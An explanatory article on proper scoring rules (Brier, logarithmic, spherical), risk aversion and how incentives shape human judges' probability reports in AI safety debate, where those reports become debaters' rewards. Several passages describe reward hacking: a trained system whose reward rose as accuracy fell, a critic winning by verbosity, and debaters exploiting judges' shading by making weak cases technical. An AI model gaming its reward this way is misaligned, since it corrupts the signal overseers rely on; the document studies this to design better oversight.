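# Proper scoring rules and incentives for honest human probability reports

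## Why would a paid judge report something other than their belief?

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a score or a payment. Statisticians and economists use scoring rules to learn how likely a person thinks something is when that person may have a reason to state a different number. A rule is proper if stating the probability one believes gives the highest expected score, and strictly proper if every other statement gives a lower one. Most of the theory and experiments on proper rules come from statistics and experimental economics. A newer use is in AI safety debate, a proposed way of training AI systems in which a human judge's stated probability can affect what the systems learn.

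### The debate setting

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so that a system trained to win debates ends up arguing honestly. Whether human judges are good enough for this has to be tested. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people in which reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though many verdicts were still wrong.

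The verdict matters beyond the single debate because it sets the debaters' reward. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes an arrangement in which the human's approval of an answer rewards the system that produced it. Training then makes the system more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges for a probability, for example 70% for answer A and 30% for answer B, rather than just a winner. Some debates leave a judge confused, and answering 55% then does less damage than having to pick a side. For future training, the researchers suggest using human judgments to build an AI judge, which would score far more debates than people could read. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, have already trained debaters against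 an AI judge, but that judge was an existing model that stayed fixed throughout. One debater received the share of the judge's votes in its favour, r, and the other received 1 − r.

A human judge's number can reach the debaters directly or through a model that imitates human judges. Either way, an error in the number becomes an error in the reward. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists "good human input" as a key assumption in its sketch of a safety argument based on debate.

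### Belief and report

A judge's belief, p, is the probability they actually assign to a claim, and their report, r, is the probability they state. A judge who finishes a debate 90% sure of answer A but enters 75% has misreported. If the same judge enters 90% but gets this sort of question right only 70% of the time, they have reported honestly but are overconfident.

Judges often give wrong verdicts that they sincerely believe. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to include jargon, padding, fallacies or an early framing of the case, and verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The true effect could plausibly be from about 3 to 14 points, and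 the researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. The judges earned $4.50, plus $0.50 for picking the real culprit. That bonus gave them no reason to accuse someone they thought innocent, so the rhetoric most likely changed what they believed. Inattention matters too. In 38% of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined in debates between humans, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side.

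Payment can reduce misreporting directly, because the judge already has a belief and only needs a reason to report it. No scoring formula can elicit a probability the judge hasn't formed, so payment can reduce mistakes in the belief itself only indirectly, such as by persuading the judge to read more slowly or ask another question.

Misreporting and honest miscalibration can produce the same record of reports and outcomes. If a judge reports 75% in a hundred debates and the favoured answer is right in 90 of them, the judge may have believed 90% and shaded the reports down, or may have believed 75% and been underconfident. To tell these apart, a researcher has to vary the payment and see whether the reports change.

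In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) let judges abstain. The initial payments made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure. When the team raised that threshold to 75% for the same task, abstentions rose from about 7–8% of answers to 20–26%. The team also told judges about the change and reminded them that abstaining was far better than being wrong, so the increase can't be attributed to the payments alone.

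### Simple payments that fail

The simplest scheme, a flat hourly wage, pays a judge the same for answering 50% or 100% on every question as for carefully reporting their belief. Many judges will be honest anyway, but they have no financial reason to be, so even a slight motive to do otherwise, such as wanting to finish early or not wanting to look foolish, is enough to change what they report. Michael and colleagues paid by the hour and relied on a leaderboard to make judges care about their scores.

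A fixed bonus for picking the right answer, like the $0.50 in the detective study, does a little better. A judge who wants the bonus should name the answer they think more likely, regardless of how they feel about risk. But their choice reveals little about their confidence, because a judge at 51% and a judge at 99% pick the same answer and face the same payments.

Paying in proportion to the probability that the judge gave to the true answer does not fix this problem. A judge who gave it 80% gets $0.80, and a judge who gave it 30% gets $0.30. This looks fair because it rewards confidence in the truth, but judges can usually expect to earn more by reporting something other than their belief.

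We can see why by calculating each report's expected value, which is the average of the possible payments weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the judge believes answer A is 70% likely.

| Report for A | Payment if A is true (70%) | Payment if B is true (30%) | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 70% (honest) | $0.70 | $0.30 | $0.58 |
| 80% | $0.80 | $0.20 | $0.62 |
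| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.70 |

Each extra ten points of claimed confidence adds four cents. For a belief p and a report r, the expected payment is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r. This is a straight line in r that slopes upwards when p is above one half and downwards when p is below, so the best report is always 0% or 100%. Even a judge who believes 51% should report 100%. The researcher gets no more information than from the fixed bonus, and gets it in a misleading form. Proper rules avoid this problem by making the expected payment a curve that peaks where the report equals the belief.

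### Judges who dislike risk

The calculation above assumed a risk-neutral judge, one who cares only about the average payment. Many people are risk averse, meaning they would rather have a smaller sum for certain than a gamble with a higher average payment.

The standard way to describe this is with utility, a number for how much an amount of money is worth to the person who receives it. If each extra dollar matters less than the one before, utility rises more slowly as the amount grows. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the amount. A coin toss for $64 or nothing has an expected value of $32. Its outcomes have utilities of 8 and 0, which average 4, the same as the utility of a certain $16. This person would therefore give up the coin toss for any sure payment above $16. That amount, half the expected value, is called the certainty equivalent of the gamble.

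A payment rule that leads a risk-neutral judge to report honestly can fail when the judge is risk-averse. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who believes that a project has a 75% chance of success and whom an investor pays under a common proper rule. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50% pays 75 in either case. A risk-neutral analyst reports honestly, but a sufficiently risk-averse one reports 50% to get the certain 75. An analyst with square-root utility values the honest report's uncertain payment at about 79.5, so they would not report 50%, but they would still gain slightly by reporting a little under 75%.

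How a paid judge's report differs from their belief depends on the payment scheme and the judge's attitude to risk. If pay is proportional to the probability the judge gave to the actual outcome, a risk-neutral judge has an incentive to claim certainty. Under a proper scoring rule, a risk-averse judge may report a probability closer to 50% than their actual belief.

### What a misreport does to the debaters

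Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. These scores are never above zero, and they fall steeply as the probability gets small. Suppose a trainer used them as rewards, and the judge believes that answer A is 90% likely.

| Judge's report for A | Reward for debater A | Reward for debater B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
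| 90% (honest) | −0.15 | −3.32 | 3.17 |
| 75% (shaded) | −0.42 | −2.00 | 1.58 |

Shading the report by fifteen points halves the gap. If A is the true answer, the gap is the advantage of having argued for the truth, and that advantage is the training signal. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes comparing methods of supervising strong AI systems by a very similar quantity, which is how much higher an agent scores when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one, with scores measured in logarithms of the judge's probabilities.

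The trainer could make up for a smaller gap by doubling every reward if all judges shaded in the same way, but they are unlikely to. Suppose three judges all believe 90%, but one shades to 75%, one reports honestly and one exaggerates to 99%. The gaps between the debaters' rewards are then 1.58, 3.17 and 6.63, a fourfold variation that has nothing to do with the arguments. (A report of 100% would be worse still, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.) Rewards can also contain other terms. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, subtracted a penalty when a critique ran over its word limit, and a fixed penalty counts for twice as much relative to the gap between the debaters once that gap has halved.

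A less obvious danger is that debaters can exploit shading that follows a pattern. In the table, debater B loses the argument either way but gains 1.32 when the judge shades. If judges become cautious whenever a debate turns technical, a debater with a weak case benefits from making it technical. Debaters are likely to learn such tactics in training. When Kenton and colleagues trained a system on mathematics problems with an AI judge and no opposing critic, its reward kept rising while its answers became less accurate. Adding a critic largely prevented this, but in early runs without a word limit the critic won almost every time by writing at length, which the judge favoured. These were an AI judge's errors, but a consistent pattern of misreporting by human judges could be exploited in the same way.

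### What a good payment scheme needs

Honesty has to be the judge's best choice across the whole job. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, point out that paying someone to report a belief can distort another decision tied to it. Debate judges sometimes make such decisions, as in the experiments of Michael and colleagues, where the judge also chose when to end the debate.

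The scheme also has to make effort worthwhile, which a proper rule does not guarantee. Liu and Saona note that the gain from being well informed may not justify the effort of becoming informed. Under their example rule, scaled so that the highest possible payment is $1, a judge who reads nothing and reports 50% gets $0.75. A judge who reads carefully for half an hour and ends up 90% sure of either answer expects $0.91, only $0.16 more.

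Raising the stakes fifty-fold lifts that gain to $8, but the judge who reads nothing now collects $37.50, so the payments also have to stay affordable. Liu and Saona therefore cap the payment in every outcome, because a limit on the average would still allow enormous payments in rare cases. They also never let the payment fall below zero, so the judge never owes money.

A scoring rule does little to encourage honesty unless judges can understand that it rewards honest reports, or at least have reason to trust a plain account of it. Pęski and Stewart stress that if no distortion is profitable under a scheme, the researcher can truthfully tell people that they will maximise their expected payment by choosing what they think best and then reporting what they believe.

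Finally, someone has to find out the right answer, since every payment discussed here except the flat wage depends on it. Michael and colleagues could score their judges because they used reading-comprehension questions with known answers. Debate is meant for questions without known answers, and Kenton and colleagues remark that a developer who had the correct answers would simply train on them. An audit establishes the true answer for a selected claim so that reports on it can be scored. This makes scoring possible for some claims, but audits are likely to be most expensive for the claims that people find hardest to judge.

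## What makes a scoring rule proper, and how do the Brier and logarithmic rules differ?

Take a claim that will turn out to be either true or false. A scoring rule for it consists of two functions of the judge's report r: S(r, 1), the score if the claim is true, and S(r, 0), the score if it is false. A judge with belief p who reports r has an expected score of

p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0).

A scoring rule is proper if, for every belief p, no report has a higher expected score than r = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. These definitions are from Gneiting and Raftery (2005), *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, simplified to a yes-or-no claim. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, uses "proper" only for the strict version. Most recent papers treat the score as a penalty to minimise, which only reverses the signs.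 Here a higher score is better.

Only a strictly proper payment rule gives a judge a reason to report their belief rather than any other number. A flat wage is proper, because no report earns more than the honest one, but every dishonest report earns just as much. The fixed bonus for naming the right answer is also proper, if we count any report above 50% as naming "true". A judge who believes 70% can do no better than report 70%, but does equally well with 51% or 100%. Paying the judge the probability they gave to the correct answer is not even proper.

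The proofs below assume a judge who cares only about the average score, since risk aversion can change the best report.

### The Brier rule

The Brier rule scores a report by its squared distance from the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. In a form convenient for payment, the judge receives 1 − (1 − r)² if the claim is true and 1 − r² if it is false. The expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²],

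which multiplies out to 1 − p + 2pr − r². To find the best report, take the slope of this expression as r changes, which is 2p − 2r. The slope is positive while r is below p, zero at r = p and negative above it. The expected payment therefore climbs to a single peak at the honest report and falls away on both sides, whatever the belief.

For the judge who believes that answer A is 70% likely, the payments are as follows.

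| Report for A | Payment if A is true (70%) | Payment if B is true (30%) | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 70% (honest) | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.79 |
| 80% | $0.96 | $0.36 | $0.78 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.70 |

Claiming certainty was the best choice when pay was proportional to the stated probability. Here it is the worst of the four.

The Brier rule comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to grade forecasters at the US Weather Bureau without tempting them into "playing the system". He observed that a forecaster often finds it easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to analyse the weather. His formula adds up the squared errors for every category, so with two categories, rain and no rain, it counts each error twice and ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast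 to 2 for the worst possible. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, attributes the factor of two to tradition.

In Brier's example, ten forecasts earned an average penalty of 0.19. It rained three of the ten times, and saying 30% every time would have earned a penalty of 0.42. Brier showed that the observed frequency is the best constant forecast, and he wrote that anyone who gave only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself". Later readers disagree about how much he proved. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit him with showing that the rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest, whereas Border, in *Convexity and incentive design*, finds the argument hard to follow.

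### The logarithmic rule

The logarithmic rule gives the judge the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what turned out true: ln r if the claim is true and ln(1 − r) if it is false. The scores are zero at best and otherwise negative. The expected score is

p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r),

and its slope is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r). The slope is zero when p(1 − r) = (1 − p)r, and cancelling pr from both sides leaves p = r. It is positive below that point and negative above it, so the honest report is again the only peak. For a judge who is completely certain, one of the two terms disappears and the best report is 0% or 100%, which is also honest.

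Under proportional pay, raising the report r by one point gains or loses the judge one cent whatever the value of r, so the best report is an extreme one. Under the logarithmic rule, a small increase in r brings a gain proportional to 1/r if the event happens and a loss proportional to 1/(1 − r) if it doesn't, so the gain shrinks and the loss grows as r rises. For a belief of 70%, they balance at a report of 70%, where the gain weighted by its probability is 0.7 × 1/0.7 = 1 and the weighted loss is 0.3 × 1/0.3 = 1. The Brier rule balances at the same report, with a gain of 2(1 − r) and a loss of 2r.

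Gneiting and Raftery trace the logarithmic rule back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, and Border credits Good with a proof that it is strictly proper. Both rules are in everyday use. Waghmare and Ziegel report that two large public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, score their users with the Brier rule and the logarithmic rule, respectively. The base of the logarithm is unimportant because changing it only rescales the scores. For example, the base-2 logarithms in Michael and colleagues' debate scores are natural logarithms divided by 0.693.

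### Tangent lines to a convex curve

The two proofs look like separate pieces of luck with algebra, but one picture covers both of them and every other proper rule.

Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest judge whose belief is p. For the Brier payments, G(p) = 1 − p + p², which is 1 at p = 0 and p = 1 and falls to 0.75 at p = 0.5, because a judge who is certain expects a higher score than one who is unsure. For the logarithmic rule, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and about −0.69 at p = 0.5. Both curves are convex, meaning that a tangent line never rises above the curve. They are also strictly convex, meaning that each tangent line touches the curve at only one point.

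The general theorem is that a scoring rule is proper exactly when some convex function G generates it through

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r),

where G′(r) is the slope of the curve at r. The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex. (The theorem allows a score of minus infinity, but only for a judge who gave the actual outcome a probability of zero.)

To find the payments geometrically, the researcher draws the tangent to the curve at the judge's report, which is marked on the horizontal axis. The tangent's height at the right-hand edge, where the probability is 1, is the payment if the claim is true. Its height at the left-hand edge, where the probability is 0, is the payment if the claim is false. With the Brier curve and a report of 70%, the curve has height 0.79 and slope 0.4, so the tangent's height is 0.79 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.91 on the right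 and 0.79 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.51 on the left, matching the payments in the table.

Because of the curve's shape, honest reports earn the highest expected payment. A judge's expected payment is the average of the tangent's heights at the two edges, weighted by the judge's belief. Since the tangent is straight, this average equals its height at the belief. A judge who believes 50% but reports 70% therefore expects 0.71, the height of the 70% tangent at the 50% mark. Reporting 50% would raise the expected payment to 0.75, the height of the curve itself. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so every misreport lowers the expected payment.

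Conversely, every proper rule is a set of tangents to a convex curve. Under any scoring rule, the expected score from a fixed report is a straight line when plotted against the judge's belief. If the rule is proper, an honest report always puts the judge on the highest of these lines, and the upper edge of a collection of straight lines is a convex curve. Each report's line touches that curve at the belief equal to the report, so it is a tangent.

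Border writes that John McCarthy stated the theorem in 1956 without a proof. Leonard Savage published his account in 1971. That same year, *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) used convex analysis to generalise McCarthy's result. Gneiting and Raftery later proved a version that covers forecasts of almost any kind of quantity.

The picture also shows why some rules are proper but not strictly proper. The fixed bonus for the right answer has a V-shaped curve, equal to the larger of p and 1 − p. Each arm is straight, so a single line is tangent at every belief along it, and a judge whose belief lies on that arm earns the same from any report on it.

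### Building other rules

Any strictly convex curve produces a strictly proper rule. For example, G(p) = p³ has slope 3p², so the formulas give S(r, 1) = 3r² − 2r³ and S(r, 0) = −2r³. As a check, the slope of the expected score is 6r(p − r), which changes from positive to negative at r = p.

This rule is not an obvious way to grade probabilities, and it treats true and false claims differently. Understating a belief of 90% by ten points worsens the expected score by 0.025, while understating a belief of 20% by ten points worsens it by 0.004. The rule could suit a researcher who cares mostly about claims that judges rate as likely. Gneiting and Raftery cite an argument by the decision theorist Robert Winkler that symmetric rules do not always reward forecasting skill appropriately.

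After the Brier and logarithmic rules, the best known is the spherical rule, which Waghmare and Ziegel trace to psychology in 1964. If a judge reports probability r, the score is r/√(r² + (1 − r)²) when the claim is true and (1 − r)/√(r² + (1 − r)²) when it is false. The report can be drawn as an arrow with coordinates r and 1 − r, which the rule stretches to length 1 so that its tip lies on a circle (or a sphere, with three possible answers). The expected score is how far the judge's belief, drawn as another arrow, extends in the direction of the report, so it is greatest when the two arrows point the same way. A report of 70% scores about 0.92 if the claim is true and 0.39 if it is false, and all scores lie between 0 and 1.

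Mark Schervish's description of proper rules uses small bets instead of curves, with one bet for every threshold q between 0% and 100%. A judge whose report is above q bets on "true" and loses q if the claim is false. A judge whose report is below q bets on "false" and loses 1 − q if the claim is true. Betting on "true" has the smaller expected loss when (1 − p)q is less than p(1 − q), which simplifies to p > q. Reporting r = p therefore puts the judge on the better side of every bet.

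Proper rules differ only in how much weight they put on each bet. The fixed bonus puts all its weight on a single bet at 50%, which is why it reveals so little. The Brier rule weights all the bets equally. The logarithmic rule gives the bet at threshold q a weight of 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 99%. This heavier weighting near 0% and 100% is the main practical difference between the logarithmic and Brier rules.

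### What a misreport costs

The expected loss from a misreport is the gap between the curve and the tangent, measured at the judge's belief. This gap is called a Bregman divergence. For the Brier rule, the expected payment 1 − p + 2pr − r² equals 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)². Only the last term depends on the report r, so the loss is (r − p)², the squared distance between report and belief.

For the logarithmic rule, subtract the expected score of the misreport from that of the honest report:

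[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] − [p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)] = p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the belief to the report, a standard measure in information theory of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. It is zero only when r = p, and it becomes infinite if the judge reports 0% or 100% without being certain.

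Suppose one judge believes 50% and reports 40%, and another believes 99% and reports 89%. Both reports are ten points off, so under the Brier rule each judge's expected loss from misreporting is 0.1² = 0.01. Under the logarithmic rule, the first judge's expected loss is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) = 0.1116 − 0.0912, or about 0.020. The second judge's is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.89) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.11) = 0.1054 − 0.0240, or about 0.081, which is four times as much. The second loss is larger because the logarithmic rule depends on ratios of probabilities, and reporting 89% instead of 99% raises the stated probability that the claim is false elevenfold, from 1% to 11%.

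| Belief | Report | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss | Spherical loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| 99% | 89% | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.006 |
| 89% | 99% | 0.010 | 0.169 | 0.006 |
| 90% | 75% | 0.023 | 0.072 | 0.020 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.008 | 0.144 | 0.005 |

The columns are in different units, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The spherical rule's penalties are strongest near 50%, the opposite of the logarithmic rule's. The second and third rows show that the logarithmic rule also penalizes exaggeration more than shading of the same size, at least near certainty. Savage proved that a proper rule on a yes-or-no claim can penalize exaggeration and shading equally for all pairs of belief and report only if its loss is proportional to the squared distance between belief and report, as the Brier rule's is.

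The last two rows repeat the judges from the debate example, who believed 90% and reported either 75% (shading) or 99% (exaggerating). When the debaters' rewards were logarithmic, exaggerating changed the gap between those rewards more than twice as much as shading did. A judge paid by the logarithmic rule also loses twice as much by exaggerating as by shading, but a judge paid by the Brier rule loses only about a third as much. This is a reason to pay the judge logarithmically if the debaters' rewards are logarithmic. It doesn't apply if the debaters receive r and 1 − r, because a ten-point error then changes the gap by the same amount anywhere on the probability scale.

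Neyman points out that the same formulas measure how much an honest mistake lowers a judge's expected score, with the true probability in place of the belief. Suppose that claims of some kind are true 90% of the time, and that one judge sincerely believes 75% while another sincerely believes 99%. Over a long run, the Brier rule will rank the overconfident judge higher and the logarithmic rule will rank the underconfident judge higher, and collecting more data will not change this. Both rules give each judge an incentive to be honest, but they differ in which error they penalize more, so a researcher who also uses the scores to select judges has to decide first which error is worse.

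### Questions with more than two answers

Another difference textbooks often list is that the logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the true answer. For a yes-or-no claim, this does not distinguish the rules, because the probability of the true answer determines the probability of the false one, and every rule here could be written using only the true answer's probability. With three or more possible answers, the logarithmic rule is the only strictly proper rule with this property, apart from shifting and rescaling.

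Suppose a question has answers A, B and C, and A is correct. One judge reports 60%, 20% and 20%, and another reports 60%, 40% and 0%. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the correct answer, so both judges score ln 0.6, about −0.51. In Brier's original formula, the first judge's penalty is 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.24 and the second's is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0 = 0.32. The second penalty is larger because that judge put all the remaining probability on one wrong answer instead of splitting it between two.

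Experts disagree about whether a score should depend on how the forecaster divides probability among the wrong answers. The statistician José Bernardo argued that only the probability close to the true value should count when assessing a scientist's conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery consider this debatable, and they note that atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that give credit for near misses. In debates, the question arises only when there are more than two candidate answers. The logarithmic rule is then easier for judges to understand, because their score depends only on the probability they gave the correct answer.

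### Turning a score into pay

A raw score can be negative, and researchers generally cannot collect money from judges. They can instead pay a + b × score, where b is positive and both numbers are fixed in advance. This shifts and scales the expected payment from every report in the same way, so the same report remains best. With the Brier rule scaled to a maximum of $10, a judge who reports 90% gets $9.90 if the claim is true and $1.90 if it is false, and no report under this rule can lead to a negative payment. The added amount a may differ between true and false claims, since the judge's report does not affect whether the claim is true. The size of b is a separate choice that depends on how much the expected loss should be worth in money.

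Adding up or averaging payments over many claims also preserves the incentive to report honestly, as Lindgren shows. Other adjustments can destroy that incentive, even if they look just as harmless. For example, meteorologists often use skill scores, which express a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. These scores are meant to make comparisons fairer when some questions are harder than others. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

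The Brier skill score can strongly reward a dishonest report when it covers a single claim. The score is 1 minus the judge's squared error divided by the squared error of a reference forecast. Suppose the reference is a base rate of 20% and the judge believes the claim is 50% likely. The reference's squared error is 0.64 if the claim is true and 0.04 if it is false, so dividing by it makes an error on a false claim count sixteen times as much as the same error on a true one. The judge's best report is therefore 1/17, or about 6%, despite their belief of 50%. The distortion fades when one skill score covers a large number of independent forecasts, but a judge who sees a dozen debates does not make that many.

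### Capping the logarithmic rule

The logarithmic rule has no lowest score. A judge who gave the actual outcome a probability of 10% scores −2.30, one who gave it 1% scores −4.61, and each further tenfold drop in the probability lowers the score by another 2.30. A judge who gave it 0% scores minus infinity. Adding a fixed sum to the score cannot make every payment non-negative, so anyone who pays by this rule has to set a minimum score, and how they do this affects whether judges report honestly.

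The safer method is to limit the reports, for example with a slider that runs only from 1% to 99%. The lowest possible score is then ln 0.01, and the researcher can pay (ln(probability given to the truth) − ln 0.01)/ln 99 dollars, which ranges from $0 to $1. A judge whose belief lies within the range still does best by reporting it. A judge who believes 99.9% does best by reporting 99%, because the expected payment rises all the way to the end of the slider, so the researcher can't distinguish a belief of 99% from one of 99.99%. If the form instead accepts any number but pays reports above 99% as though they were 99%, a judge whose belief is above 99% expects the same payment from reporting that belief as from reporting 100%. In the geometric picture, the curve follows the logarithmic one between 1% and 99% and continues along straight tangents at either end.

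Scaling both rules to a maximum payment of $1 makes them comparable. Reporting 40% for a belief of 50% costs one cent under the Brier rule and about 0.4 cents under the capped logarithmic rule. Reporting 89% for a belief of 99% costs one cent and about 1.8 cents, respectively. The capped rule also pays $0.85 to a judge who reports 50% on everything, compared with $0.75 under the Brier rule. Widening the slider to run from 0.1% to 99.9% raises that $0.85 to $0.90 and cuts the cost of the first misreport to 0.3 cents. For a fixed maximum payment, extending the slider closer to certainty weakens the incentive in the middle of the range, where a confused judge's reports are likely to be.

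The other method leaves the reports alone and sets a minimum score of ln 0.01, but the resulting rule is no longer proper. Once a report passes 99%, raising it further improves the score if the claim is true and doesn't lower it if the claim is false, so reporting 100% is better than any other report above 99%. This also gives some judges with beliefs below 99% a reason to exaggerate. A judge who believes a claim is 98% likely expects a score of −0.098 from reporting honestly and 0.02 × ln 0.01 = −0.092 from reporting 100%. Judges maximize their expected score by reporting 100% when their belief is above about 97.3% and 0% when it is below about 2.7%.

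If the trainer also calculates the debaters' rewards as logarithms of the same reports, limiting the slider's range keeps those rewards finite too, whereas capping the judge's losses does not.

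## How does a judge's attitude to risk change the reported probability?

The analyst in Liu and Saona's example believes a project is 75% likely to succeed. Under the Brier (quadratic) rule with a top payment of 100, reporting 75% pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails. The analyst can avoid all risk by reporting 50%, which pays 75 either way. A risk-averse judge usually does better to move the report only part of the way toward 50%, and how far depends on their utility function.

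### The best report for a risk-averse judge

Let a = 1 − (1 − r)² be the payment if the claim is true and b = 1 − r² the payment if it is false. A judge with utility function u chooses the report r that maximises p·u(a) + (1 − p)·u(b). Raising r slightly increases a at the rate 2(1 − r) and reduces b at the rate 2r. At the best report, the gain and the loss balance:

p·u′(a)·2(1 − r) = (1 − p)·u′(b)·2r.

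Here u′ is marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more money. Rearranging gives

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × u′(a)/u′(b).

The reported odds equal the odds the judge believes, multiplied by the ratio of marginal utilities in the two outcomes. *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (Kiefer, 2016) gives a condition of this form for the quadratic rule.

For a risk-neutral judge the ratio is 1, so the report equals the belief. When the report is above 50%, the payment is larger if the claim is true. A risk-averse judge values an extra dollar less when they already have more, so the ratio is below 1 and the report is lower than the belief. Below 50%, the payment is larger if the claim is false, so the report is higher than the belief. Risk aversion therefore moves reports towards 50%, but with a smooth utility function they never reach it. At 50% the two payments are equal and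 the ratio is 1, so a judge who leans even slightly towards one answer gains by moving off 50%.

A risk-seeking judge values an extra dollar more when they already have more, and so reports a more extreme probability than they believe. Winkler and Murphy established the effects of both risk seeking and risk aversion for the quadratic rule in 1970, using particular utility functions. According to *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* (Carvalho, 2015), they found that risk seekers report very sharp probabilities and risk-averse people report nearly even ones.

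With square-root utility, the ratio of marginal utilities is √(b/a). For a belief of 75%, the best report is about 69.4%, which pays 90.64 if the event happens and 51.84 if it doesn't. The ratio is then √(51.84/90.64) = 0.756, and multiplying the belief's odds of 3 by 0.756 gives 2.27, the odds of 69.4%. Compared with reporting 75%, this lowers the average payment by only 0.3 and narrows the gap between the two payments from 50 to 39.

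The table repeats the calculation for other beliefs. Its last two columns show the gap between the debaters' rewards if a trainer sets them using the base-2 logarithm of the judge's probabilities.

| Belief | Report with square-root utility | Reward gap if honest | Reward gap as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.5% | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 75% | 69.4% | 1.58 | 1.18 |
| 90% | 83.4% | 3.17 | 2.33 |
| 99% | 96.4% | 6.63 | 4.73 |

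Risk aversion of this kind removes about a quarter of the training signal. The figures apply to a judge who considers the payment in isolation. If the same judge adds the payment to $1,000 of savings and the top payment is $100, marginal utility differs little between the two outcomes, and a belief of 75% produces a report of 74.6%. Whether people consider small payments together with their savings is a question for experiments.

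### Other proper rules

The odds formula holds for every smooth proper rule, not just the quadratic one. If a convex curve G generates the rule, a small increase in the report r changes the two payments at the rates (1 − r)G″(r) and −rG″(r), where G″ measures how sharply the curve bends. G″ appears on both sides of the equation for the judge's best report and cancels, so the choice of rule affects that report only through the size of the two payments.

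Exponential utility, −e^(−θx), makes the comparison easy because the ratio of marginal utilities at payments a and b, e^(−θ(a − b)), depends only on the difference between the payments. Here θ measures risk aversion, and we set it to 1, with the maximum payment as the unit of money. If the maximum is $100, a judge with this utility would swap a coin toss between $100 and nothing for a certain $38. The logarithmic rule here is the version with a slider from 1% to 99%, scaled to the same maximum payment as the Brier rule.

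| Belief | Report under the Brier rule | Report under the logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 67.8% | 71.1% |
| 90% | 82.5% | 85.9% |
| 99% | 97.5% | 97.8% |

The logarithmic rule distorts reports less because its two payments are closer together over most of the range, but this closeness also reduces the penalty for misreports in the middle of the range. For a judge with exponential utility, the logarithm of the report's odds is a fixed fraction of the logarithm of the belief's odds, 82% in this example. Logarithmic debater rewards therefore shrink by the same fraction in every debate, and a trainer could correct this by scaling them up. The scaling has to be set separately for judges with different θ, because their rewards shrink by different fractions.

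### Judges who weight probabilities

So far the judge has weighted each outcome's utility by its probability. Rank-dependent utility, a widely used alternative, allows the weights to differ from the probabilities. If the better of two payments has probability p, the judge gives it a decision weight w(p) and gives the worse payment 1 − w(p). A pessimist gives the better payment less weight than its probability, and an optimist gives it more.

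The scoring rule works as designed, but it elicits the judge's decision weight instead of their belief, because the weight replaces the belief in the odds formula. A judge who is 75% sure but weights this as 70% will report 70%, even if every dollar is worth the same to them.

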